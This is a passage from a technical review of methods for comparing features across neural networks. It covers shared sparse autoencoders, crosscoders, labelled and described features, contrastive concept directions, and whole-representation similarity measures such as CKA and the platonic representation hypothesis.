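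Two other tests measure properties that the training did not target. The first checks whether latents that point in similar directions in one model also do so in another. Across pairs of latents, the agreement was 0.31, compared with 0 after shuffling. In the second test, Ognev and colleagues added a latent's direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched latents. This may understate the agreement, because the test compares tokens as text. For example, a latent for geological layers raised the scores of English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. But the result may also overstate the agreement for latents in general, since most of the 280 tested were picked partly because their activations correlated well across models.

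They also steered the models with 12 shared latents. Latents for geology and for text in capitals shifted the output of all four models in the expected direction, but latents that detect single tokens, such as the names of months, did not do so at any steering strength. The shared latents have related effects in different models, but their activations match across models considerably better than their effects do.

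### Massive activations

In November 2026, Delisle and Tan described another way training can distort a dictionary. In the middle layers they studied, a few tokens had extreme values, known as massive activations, that put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. A TopK SAE can reproduce this direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. Both solutions reconstruct it equally well, so SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different sets of latents.

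The affected latents make up only about 1% of those in use, but they dominate lists of the most important ones. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2 latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from another seed.

They then tested crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets, all from Pythia-1.4B: two identical copies, two copies with the dominant component doubled in one, two different layers, and two checkpoints from the same training run. Here they ranked latents by their contribution to the reconstruction. Only 3% to 4% of the top 50 recurred when they retrained the crosscoder from another seed. When they removed the dominant component before encoding and added it back after decoding, 83% to 93% recurred. Across the whole dictionary, 60% to 73% of latents recurred with or without this correction.

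This experiment measures whether a crosscoder's latents reappear when it is retrained, not whether two model families share features. It still matters for comparing models, because a crosscoder's most important latents, which a researcher may examine first, could be products of one training run. SharedSAE is probably less affected by this problem, because in the layers that Ognev and colleagues used, no position had an activation more than eight times the median size. They also report that explained variance differed by no more than 0.003 for each model across three SharedSAE runs with different seeds. The runs may still have learned different latents, since SAEs with different dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well.

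### Features found in only one model

Shared training also tends to hide differences. A latent that helps to reconstruct two models reduces the loss more than one that helps a single model, so it is more likely to be among the limited number of active latents. In SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues found only 24 latents (0.07%) that respond in just one model. This is weak evidence of how many features are specific to a model, because the training gave such latents almost no chance to form.

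Jiralerspong and Bricken addressed this in February 2026 with dedicated-feature crosscoders. They divide the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. If f_A, f_B and f_S are the three lists of activations, the reconstructions are

â_A = D_A[f_A, f_S]

â_B = D_B[f_B, f_S]

A latent in the part of the dictionary reserved for model A has no direction in model B, so its relative decoder norm is exactly 1. In an ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

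The first test of the method used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were present in only one of two simulated models. The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the 102 than an ordinary crosscoder, particularly when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also produced more false positives, including shared concepts assigned to a model-specific part of the dictionary. This happens because researchers must choose before training how many latents to reserve for each model, and training will fill them even if the models differ less than that.

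For the real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore added a check that doesn't rely on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activation space to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered each model with its version of the direction and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. If the translated direction doesn't reproduce the latent's effect in the other model, the latent is more likely to be specific to the first. The dedicated latents scored as specific more often than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder, while shared latents scored about the same in both crosscoders. A failure to transfer doesn't prove that a latent is specific to one model, because the map may be inaccurate for that direction.

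One latent in Qwen's part of the dictionary turns censorship of topics sensitive to the Chinese government up or down. Its counterpart in Llama's part produces claims of American superiority. In a comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen3-8B model trained by DeepSeek, a latent specific to GPT-OSS controlled whether that model refused to reproduce copyrighted text.

Model-specific latents are often harder to interpret than these examples suggest. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these latents tend to be active on more inputs and to respond to several unrelated things.

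Small differences are also easy to miss. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied models before and after training on a narrow task, such as learning a false fact. The changes were rare and small, so an ordinary crosscoder could leave them out and still reconstruct the activations almost as well. They added a term to the loss that trains the non-shared latents to predict the difference between the two models' activations without the shared ones. In all ten of their test cases, this produced latents that could strengthen or suppress the newly trained behaviour. An ordinary crosscoder may therefore have no latent specific to one model even when the models differ in a way that has a large effect on behaviour.

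### Attaching a new model to an existing dictionary

A shared dictionary would save more work if new models could join without changing it. To add a model to SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything already trained and fit only an encoder, a decoder and offsets for the new model. The features that the original models jointly select provide the target in half of the training steps, and the new model selects features alone in the other half.

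They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn, training on the other three, and attaching the fourth afterward. On average, the attached model reached 98% of the explained variance of a dedicated SAE, and its latents correlated with those of the other models as strongly as if it had been included from the start. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three quarters of its layers, reached 97%. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a developer not represented in the original four, reached 101%.

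This partly answers the objection about training. An attached model had no influence on which latents the dictionary contains, so the latents can't be a compromise tailored to it. But its encoder still learned to reproduce them, so the experiment again shows that the attached model encodes the information, not that an independent SAE would have isolated the same features.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect models through a shared activation space instead of a shared list of latents. Each model has an encoder into this 3,072-dimensional space and a decoder out of it. Applying one model's encoder and then another's decoder translates an activation from the first model to the second. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and translation, and it brings different models' encodings of the same text close together. The coordinates of the shared space have no particular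 meaning, so to find individual features, one trains an SAE or a classifier in that space. The same SAE or classifier can then be used for every connected model.

To add a model, Kim and colleagues fit its encoder and decoder so that its points fall near the average of the existing models' points for the same text. They added OLMo-2-7B to a space built from four other models. Out of 3,600 candidate points from another model, the one nearest to OLMo's point for a text belonged to the same text more than 99% of the time. On sets of texts about similar subjects, the figure was 61% to 69%. Classifiers for properties such as refusal or toxicity, trained only on the four original models, worked almost as well on OLMo, with an average score of 0.959 compared with 0.966 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

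However, Kim and colleagues had selected these models for compatibility. They kept a candidate only if a linear map from it to Llama-3.2-3B could pick out the right text from 4,096 more than half of the time. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, so the map hardly worked for the ones they excluded. Success with the remaining models therefore doesn't show how often language models in general align.

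Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, add a new model to an existing dictionary by fitting only a decoder. They first train a dictionary of 65,536 latents on a panel of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then run the panel and a fifth model on the same texts, compute the latents from the panel's activations, and fit a decoder that predicts the fifth model's activations from those latents. Because the latents are computed without the fifth model, a long decoder vector shows only that a latent helps predict that model's activations. This is weaker evidence of a shared feature than being able to compute the latent from the fifth model's own activations.

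The prediction explains much less of a model's variance when the model is attached afterwards than when it belongs to the panel. Explained variance fell from 0.65 to 0.41 for Mistral-7B and from 0.47 to 0.27 for Qwen2.5-7B. Ognev and colleagues tried decoder-only attachment on their own dictionary. Gemma reached 80% of its dedicated SAE's explained variance with only a decoder, and 98% when it also had an encoder.

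Wu and Che train a second SAE on the part of the new model's activations that the panel's latents can't predict, hoping it will contain the features the panel lacks. To test this, they trained Mistral and Qwen to promote odd causes, including a fictional brand of dessert and the ancient theory of planetary epicycles. In six runs, three for each model, the second SAE's top-ranked latent corresponded to the planted behaviour. A dedicated SAE and a crosscoder, which they tested only on Mistral, both failed to find it. Without a planted behaviour, the unexplained part is harder to interpret, because a large remainder can come from the dictionary's own errors as well as from features that only the new model has. The dictionary leaves between 31% and 53% of the variance unexplained even for the panel's own models, and massive activations are among the hardest for it to reconstruct, especially in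 Qwen.

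## Can a written description or a set of examples identify a feature in any model?

Matching and shared dictionaries start from the units in a network or an SAE, and researchers then work out what those units respond to. Researchers can instead choose a property first, such as "dog" or "text in French", and look for it in each model. The property is then the same for every model, but they still have to show that each model contains something that corresponds to it.

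### Labelled images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used one set of labelled images to match units in different image classifiers to concepts. They built the set, called Broden, by combining five image collections. Its labels mark where more than a thousand concepts appear, including objects, parts of objects, textures and colours. They then ran each network on the images and compared where each unit was active with where each concept appeared.

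For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of all image locations. If M(x) is the set of pixels in image x where the unit is above its threshold, and L(x) is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, the score is

IoU = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σₓ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

IoU, or "intersection over union", is the same Jaccard overlap, with a human label in place of a second unit. Suppose a unit is above its threshold on 1,000 pixels, the label "leg" covers 1,500 pixels, and 500 pixels are in both sets. The score is 500/(1,000 + 1,500 − 500) = 0.25. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of a concept if the score is above 0.04, and they label it with its highest-scoring concept.

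Network Dissection describes its score for how well a unit matches a label as comparable across networks, because every network receives the same images and labels. Two units with the same label can still respond to different pixels. Broden, the paper's dataset, merges labels that differ only in position, so a unit for left legs and a unit for right legs would both count as leg detectors.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that few units pass even in ResNet, the most interpretable network by Bau and colleagues' own measure. One difficulty is that what a score means depends on how common the concept is. A unit's active area is only 0.5% of the total, so if a colour covers 20% of all pixels, even a unit that is active only on that colour scores at most about 0.005/0.2 = 0.025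 and fails. But if an object's label covers as many pixels as the unit's active area, the unit passes with only about 8% of that area on the object. Comparing two networks on the same concept avoids this problem. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

In another experiment, a random rotation of the 256 units of one AlexNet layer reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%. A missing detector therefore doesn't mean that the network fails to represent the concept.

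### Free-text descriptions

A fixed list of labels also excludes any property that isn't on it. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced a procedure called MILAN that writes a description instead. MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, marks the regions where the neuron is active, and looks for the description d that maximises

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

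Here E is the set of marked regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe them as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. Two models trained on people's descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven vision networks estimate these probabilities.

Subtracting the second term penalises descriptions that would fit almost anything. One neuron in the paper responds to grass near animals, but not to grass alone. Suppose "grass" has p(d | E) = 0.10 and p(d) = 0.05, while "grass near animals" has 0.06 and 0.001. On the first term alone, "grass" would score higher. With λ = 0.2, the value used in the paper, "grass" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −1.43, so the more specific description is chosen.

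MILAN can also describe neurons in networks that were not in its training data. When it was trained only on convolutional networks, its descriptions of neurons in a vision transformer had a textual similarity of 0.34 to human descriptions, compared with 0.28 and 0.35 in some tests of transfer between convolutional networks. Its errors included describing brass instruments as noodle dishes and using vague phrases such as "similar color patterns".

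### Testing a description on another unit

If a description of a neuron agrees with a person's description, that shows only that the wording fits the images that activate the neuron most. Researchers therefore score descriptions on new inputs to test whether the neuron responds to the described property elsewhere.

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran this test on SAEs for text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text. The texts were abstracts of scientific papers. GPT-4o read the five abstracts that activated a latent most, together with some that didn't activate it, and wrote a description of up to eight words. GPT-4o-mini then read the description and six other abstracts, three of which activated the latent. It read the abstracts one at a time and rated its confidence that each activated the latent, from −1 to 1.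 The score was the correlation between these ratings and whether the latent was actually active.

Such a test can give a high score to a description that is too broad. Suppose 5% of a collection is in French, and a latent is active only on French recipes, which make up 1%. The description "text in French" predicts that the latent is active on every French text, which is correct for only one in five of them. But only about 4% of the texts that don't activate the latent are in French. If the test draws three non-activating texts at random, there is an 88% chance that none is in French, and the description then gets a perfect score.

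To compare two models, one takes the description of a unit in the first model, scores it on the matching unit in the second and checks how far the score falls. Unrelated units are a useful control, because a vague description might score well on them too.

O'Neill and colleagues did a similar swap, but between two SAEs for the same embedding model instead of between two networks. They had trained one SAE on astronomy abstracts and the other on computer science abstracts. For eight astronomy latents related to machine learning, they replaced each latent's description with that of the computer science latent with the most similar direction. On average, the correlation fell by 0.07 and the F1 score by 0.06.

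This is a small test, and two of the eight latents account for nearly all of the loss. With six abstracts, a single miss can lower F1 from 1 to 0.8. The individual pairs also show that latents with similar activations do not always fit the same description, and vice versa. The two latents for artificial neural networks had almost unrelated activations (a similarity of 0.02), but swapping their descriptions caused no loss. The two latents for automation had the most similar activations of the eight pairs, at 0.77, but swapping their descriptions lowered the correlation by 0.47.

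O'Neill and colleagues also found ten pairs of latents with nearly identical directions (a cosine above 0.95) but little overlap in meaning. One pair was described as "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" in the astronomy SAE and "Subgraphs and their representations" in the computer science SAE. Both SAEs read the same embedding space, so the two descriptions refer to nearly the same direction. They probably differ because each came from papers in only one field. A researcher who compared only the descriptions would miss the match.

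### Descriptions shared by four language models

Ognev and colleagues tested whether descriptions carry over between networks, using the dictionary they had trained for four language models. They sampled 100 latents, had a language model describe them from one set of texts, and scored the descriptions on another. One score, clarity, measures whether a description is specific and unambiguous. Others measure how well the activations fit the description and whether changing the latent has the described effect.

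The first attempt used a single description per latent, based on the four models' combined activations. Only 17.2% of latents passed the filter, which required a clarity of 0.9 or higher in at least one model. The second attempt used the clearest of four descriptions, each written from one model's own top examples. This raised the share that passed to 30.0%.

The 30% of descriptions that passed transferred well, with clarity averaging 0.894 across the four models. If that average includes the model in which the description qualified, where clarity was between 0.9 and 1, the other three averaged between 0.86 and 0.89. But this result comes from about 30 latents out of a dictionary of 32,768, chosen because they were easy to describe. Sharing the dictionary probably didn't cause the low pass rate. With the single shared description, 10.6% of all description-model pairs passed, compared with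 4.1% to 10.2% for SAEs trained on one model.

Without the filter, the clarity scores of a latent in two different models had a correlation of 0.91, so latents that are easy to describe in one model tend to be easy to describe in another. The correlation doesn't show that the descriptions are good, because a description that is equally poor in every model also raises it. The scores for causal effects correlated much less, at 0.46.

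In a separate test, Ognev and colleagues wrote descriptions of 90 latents from each model's top examples and compared them only afterwards. For 88 of the 90, all four descriptions named the same concept. These latents came from the same preselected pool of 280 as in the test of promoted tokens, so the rate for the whole dictionary is probably lower. Some descriptions from the 100-latent sample are less consistent:

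| Latent | Qwen3 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22504 | should | should | should fragment | should |
| 14390 | possessive form | possessive form | word-initial uppercase fragment | possessive 's or whose |
| 2727 | word-initial uppercase fragment | word-initial uppercase fragment | word-initial uppercase fragment | word-initial uppercase fragment |
| 20781 | word-initial uppercase fragment | word-initial uppercase fragment | word-initial uppercase fragment | class or gourmet |

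The description "should" would probably be enough to find latent 22504 in any of the four models. "Word-initial uppercase fragment" wouldn't single out latent 2727, because it also describes latent 20781 in three of the models and latent 14390 in Gemma.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, also found it difficult to tell apart latents with related themes in published SAEs for Llama 3.1. They point out that nothing in an SAE's training limits how similar its latents can be. They also warn that an automatic description may leave out unusual activations. Suppose a latent is strongly active on 100 tokens about coffee and weakly active on 10,000 tokens about other things. Its top 20 examples will all concern coffee, and so will its description, although coffee makes up only about 1% of the tokens that activate it. A latent in another model that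 responds only to coffee would get the same description. Scoring the description on a random sample of each latent's active tokens, instead of only the strongest ones, would reveal the difference.

### Concepts fixed by contrasting texts

Examples can also replace a description. Ognev and colleagues searched their dictionary for 13 kinds of concept, using eight pairs of matched texts for each. They looked for latents that, in all four models, responded more to the texts with the concept than to the matched texts without it. They then checked which other texts activated these latents most. Most candidates failed this check, some because they responded to a related topic instead of the concept. One latent that passed responds to praise in both English and French.

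With a set of contrasting texts, one doesn't need an SAE at all. One can run the texts through any model and subtract the average activation on one side from the average on the other:

v = mean of h(x) over texts with the concept − mean of h(x) over texts with its opposite

Comparing a model's activations on contrasting pairs of prompts gives a direction in that model's activation space. One pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for a professional email with a request to text a friend. This pair is meant to isolate formality, but the requests also differ in medium and recipient.

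In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) specified 1,036 concepts, each with an opposite, such as honesty and deception or warmth and coldness. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Matching stories had the same setup so that, ideally, they differed only in the concept. The researchers ran all two million stories through versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b.

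A handful of examples can be enough to detect a concept in a model without being enough to determine a direction for it. With eight stories per side, the resulting direction separated new stories fairly well, but two directions from different sets of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories per side, the cosine similarity was above 0.99.

To compare the models, they listed the cosines between each concept's direction and the other 1,035 directions in the same model, then computed the rank correlation between lists from different models for the same concept. The median correlation was 0.987. The lowest values were for procedural concepts, such as "exact closed-form solution" at 0.868.

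A high correlation here doesn't show that each concept has a precise counterpart. Four broad dimensions account for half of the strength of Qwen's 1,036 directions, and the largest roughly separates good conduct from bad. Two models that agreed only on such broad dimensions could still have very similar lists. In Qwen, the directions for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.94, so to identify warmth, a test would also have to show that warmth in one model matches warmth in another better than it matches empathy there.

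### How much of the agreement comes from the texts

All three models read the same stories, and the two sides of a pair use different words. In the English stories about admitting or hiding an error, "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 stories on one side and in none on the other. Scherbakov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases. Its AUROC for the median concept was 0.986, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Any model that represents the words of a story could therefore produce similar relations among the concepts.

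To test whether the directions depended on a few distinctive words, they replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten concepts with neutral nouns and extracted the directions again. The cosine with the original direction was at least 0.94 for eight of the concepts, and the lowest of the ten was 0.78. For most of the concepts, then, the direction did not depend on those words alone, but it could still have depended on the words that were not replaced.

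*World Properties without World Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with stories about twelve emotions, whose writer was not allowed to name the emotion or use synonyms. Each story was represented by an average of static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. On new topics, these averages separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Banning an emotion's name therefore still leaves other words that indicate the emotion.

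Steering avoids this objection because it tests what a direction does inside the model. Scherbakov and colleagues added their directions to the activations of all three models and had a language model judge the output for the concept, relevance and fluency. At the best settings, the combined score averaged 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2. The directions also raised the scores of particular output words, but the words differed between models. The top 20 words for the same concept had a Jaccard overlap of 0.028, compared with 0.001 for different concepts.

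"The direction for fear" has no definite meaning until one specifies both the texts and the extraction procedure. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) extracted directions for 21 emotions from twelve small models, using the same short passages for each, and compared the models' patterns of similarity among the emotions. Between five model families, these patterns correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. Jeong also compared two extraction methods within a single model, reading activations either while the model processed the passages or while it wrote its own emotional stories. Agreement between the methods was only 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.09 in Mistral 7B, far lower than the agreement between different models given the same passages.

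Giving models the same prompts is also different from giving them the same texts, because each model writes its own answers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) adapted earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and gave each role the same 240 questions under five different instructions. They then averaged the activations over each model's own answers.

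Each model has its own dimensions along which the roles vary most, and the roles' positions on these dimensions can be correlated across models. On the main dimension, which runs from fantastical characters to roles close to an ordinary AI assistant, every pair of models correlated above 0.92. On the second, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, but neither correlated with Gemma above 0.61. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56, and both were almost unrelated to Gemma. The agreement on the main dimension is harder to attribute to shared wording, since each model wrote its own text. But the models may have used similar words for similar roles, and the judge kept only answers that expressed the role.

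### Is the concept a unit in either model?

Subtracting averages gives a direction for any two sets of texts, even if no model treats the difference between them as one feature. If activations are sums of features, as in the formula a = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, the extracted direction is

v = Σᵢ (x̄ᵢ⁺ − x̄ᵢ⁻) wᵢ

where x̄ᵢ⁺ and x̄ᵢ⁻ are the average strengths of feature i in the two sets. Every feature that differs on average contributes. Suppose formality is stronger by 1 in a set of professional emails than in a set of text messages, and a separate feature for email is also stronger by 1. The "formality" direction is then the sum of the two features' directions. If a second model has the same two features, it will produce the same mixture, and the models will appear to share a feature that neither has.

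Matched stories reduce this problem, but people who admit errors also tend to apologise, so a direction for admitting error may include some apology. Whether that is a mistake depends on how one defines the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues define a concept by a pair of opposites, because choosing a different opposite can yield a different direction.

None of these methods can find a shared feature that no one has specified or described. Network Dissection gives a low score to a unit that responds perfectly to a property missing from Broden, in any network. Testing with a list of 1,036 concepts can show how many of those concepts several models distinguish, but not what share of their own features the models have in common.

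## What does similarity between whole representations say about single features?

Researchers can compare two whole layers without choosing concepts or even units. They run both models on the same inputs and score the layers on whether inputs that are close together in one activation space are also close together in the other. Much of the evidence that large models are becoming alike consists of such scores. Researchers can learn little about single features from them, because two layers can score perfectly without any of their units matching, and layers whose units all have perfect matches can still score zero.

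### Three similarity measures

Suppose networks A and B each have one neuron for French and one for recipes. In A, the French neuron's activation is 2 or 0 and the recipe neuron's is 1 or 0. In B, these values are swapped.

| Text | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|
| French recipe | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| French news report | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| English recipe | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| English news report | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

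Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the two networks' dissimilarity matrices, whose entries are the distances between activations:

D(i, j) = ‖h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ)‖

The score is the correlation between the two networks' lists of distances, often computed on ranks. The four texts form six pairs. In A, the French recipe is at distance 1 from the French news report and 2 from the English recipe, and in B these distances are swapped. The rank correlation over all six pairs is 0.5.

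Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses products of activations instead of distances. Let X and Y be the two layers' tables of activations, with one row per input and each column centred on its mean. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is the product of one column of X and one column of Y, summed over the inputs. After centring, A's French neuron has the activations 1, 1, −1 and −1, and B's has 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so their entry is 2. The entry for the two recipe neurons is also 2, and the mixed entries are 0. The numerator is therefore 2² + 2² = 8. Each factor in the denominator is √(4² + 1²) = √17, so the CKA is 8/17, or about 0.47.

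Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores how large the distances are. If Nₖ(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i, the score for n inputs is

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i)| / k

With k = 1, the French recipe's nearest neighbour is the French news report in A and the English recipe in B. The other three texts also have different nearest neighbours in the two networks, so the overlap is 0.

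Yet A and B have the same features by the strictest of the earlier criteria, since each neuron's response in B is a constant multiple of its counterpart's in A. The scores are low only because French contributes more to the distances in A and recipes contribute more in B.

### Why a perfect score pairs no features

If we rotate a copy of A by 45 degrees, its neurons no longer have counterparts in A, as in the earlier example. But the rotation preserves all distances and dot products, so all three scores between A and the copy are 1.

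The numerator of CKA adds up the squared products of every column in one table with every column in the other, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* points out. Between A and an unrotated copy, the four squared products are 16, 0, 0 and 1. Between A and the rotated copy, they are 8, 8, 0.5 and 0.5. Both sets add up to 17, so CKA gives two clean matches the same score as four partial ones.

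| Measure | A and its rotated copy | A and B | A and B with texts shuffled (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last column shows the average score from randomly assigning B's activations to the four texts. For CKA, this average is slightly higher than the real score, so a CKA of 0.47 would not be evidence of similarity here.

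CKA is much better at matching layers than at matching features. The 2019 paper tested layer matching on ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, trained from different random starts. For any given layer, the layer with the highest CKA in another copy was the corresponding one 99.3% of the time. Several versions of canonical correlation analysis, which allows arbitrary linear transformations, found the right layer at most 15% of the time.

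The same paper examined which parts of the activation spaces produced the similarity. CKA gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. In a 64-unit layer near the output, two networks shared only about ten dimensions, and the dataset had ten classes. A high CKA can therefore come from a few broad distinctions.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Based on these measures, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different modalities (kinds of data, such as text and images) are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with training data as the shadows and the world as what casts them.

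For part of their evidence, they grouped 78 image models by how many tasks each could solve in a standard benchmark. The most capable models had the highest neighbour overlap with one another. They also compared image models with language models by giving the image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, treating each picture and its caption as one shared input. Language models that predicted text better had a higher overlap with image models, and more detailed captions also raised the overlap.

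Huh and colleagues supported the hypothesis with an argument about an idealised world, in which every event produces exactly one image and one text. A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations picked at random. With enough data, its embeddings f satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and c is a constant. Because images and texts correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both. An image model and a language model would then have the same dot products, up to a constant.

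Real images and texts don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues note that words may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to put in a picture. They also point out that the overlap between language and image models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

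Whether the models agree is also a separate question from whether they represent reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align across modalities but calls the platonic version unmotivated. It objects that Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

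### How similar do unrelated representations look?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One reason is that the chance level of CKA rises with layer width. For two unrelated layers of width d and a sample of n inputs, it grows roughly in proportion to d/n as long as d is small compared with n. If all coordinates vary independently and equally, it is about d/(n + d), so with 1,024 inputs it is 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance level but doesn't remove it. For overlap between sets of k nearest neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

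The other reason is depth, because researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 144.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs, using the same order for all its layers, and compute the highest score over all layer pairs again. They repeat this many times and take the level τ that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

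s_cal = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. A perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them.

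### What happens on larger test sets?

With 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1% of the test set, and some of them may not be very similar to the input. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for each input's neighbours in much larger collections. When the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million images and captions, the neighbour overlap between the image model DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same modality still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

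In the paper's example, when there are few images, the only other car may be a car's nearest neighbour in both models. With millions, the nearest neighbour in the image model is a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car. An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 10 neighbours out of 15 million, so the models have something in common. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew.

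They also checked whether better language models still align more with image models. The earlier trend partly continued in recent models when "better" was measured by general language ability, but levelled off when it was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. On those tests, the trend line fitted to the older models predicted the new scores worse than guessing their average.

Koepke and colleagues compared image and language models on ImageNet photographs with captions of up to 500 words to find out what the models share. They used the agreement between two image models as a ceiling. Between image and language models, CKA reached 83% to 92% of the ceiling, but RSA reached only 51% to 58%. RSA peaked at 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 when they kept all directions. Most of the agreement therefore concerns a few broad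 dimensions, far too few to identify thousands of individual features.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share coarse categories but organise finer detail differently. However, in their results RSA reached a larger share of the ceiling among photographs of a single kind of object (77% to 85%) than among all photographs, which fits this conclusion less well. The models apparently also share some fine distinctions, but combine them with the coarse ones in different proportions.

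### Shared relations or shared distances?

Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them, so the measures differed both in scale and in their use of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated these two differences with a global measure that ignores distances. It uses each model's minimum spanning tree, which connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, this score rose with model size even after calibration.

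They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well its length agrees in the two models:

weight = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

Here D_A and D_B are the two lengths, scaled to make the models comparable, and τ, which is unrelated to the threshold above, sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and 0.39 for τ = 0.1. With τ = 0.1, the average scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. With τ = 0.01, they fell to about 6% for both.

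Weights below 1 necessarily lower the scores, so the drop alone proves little. The scores also increased less with model size as the tolerance shrank, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

### Are the studies measuring the same thing?

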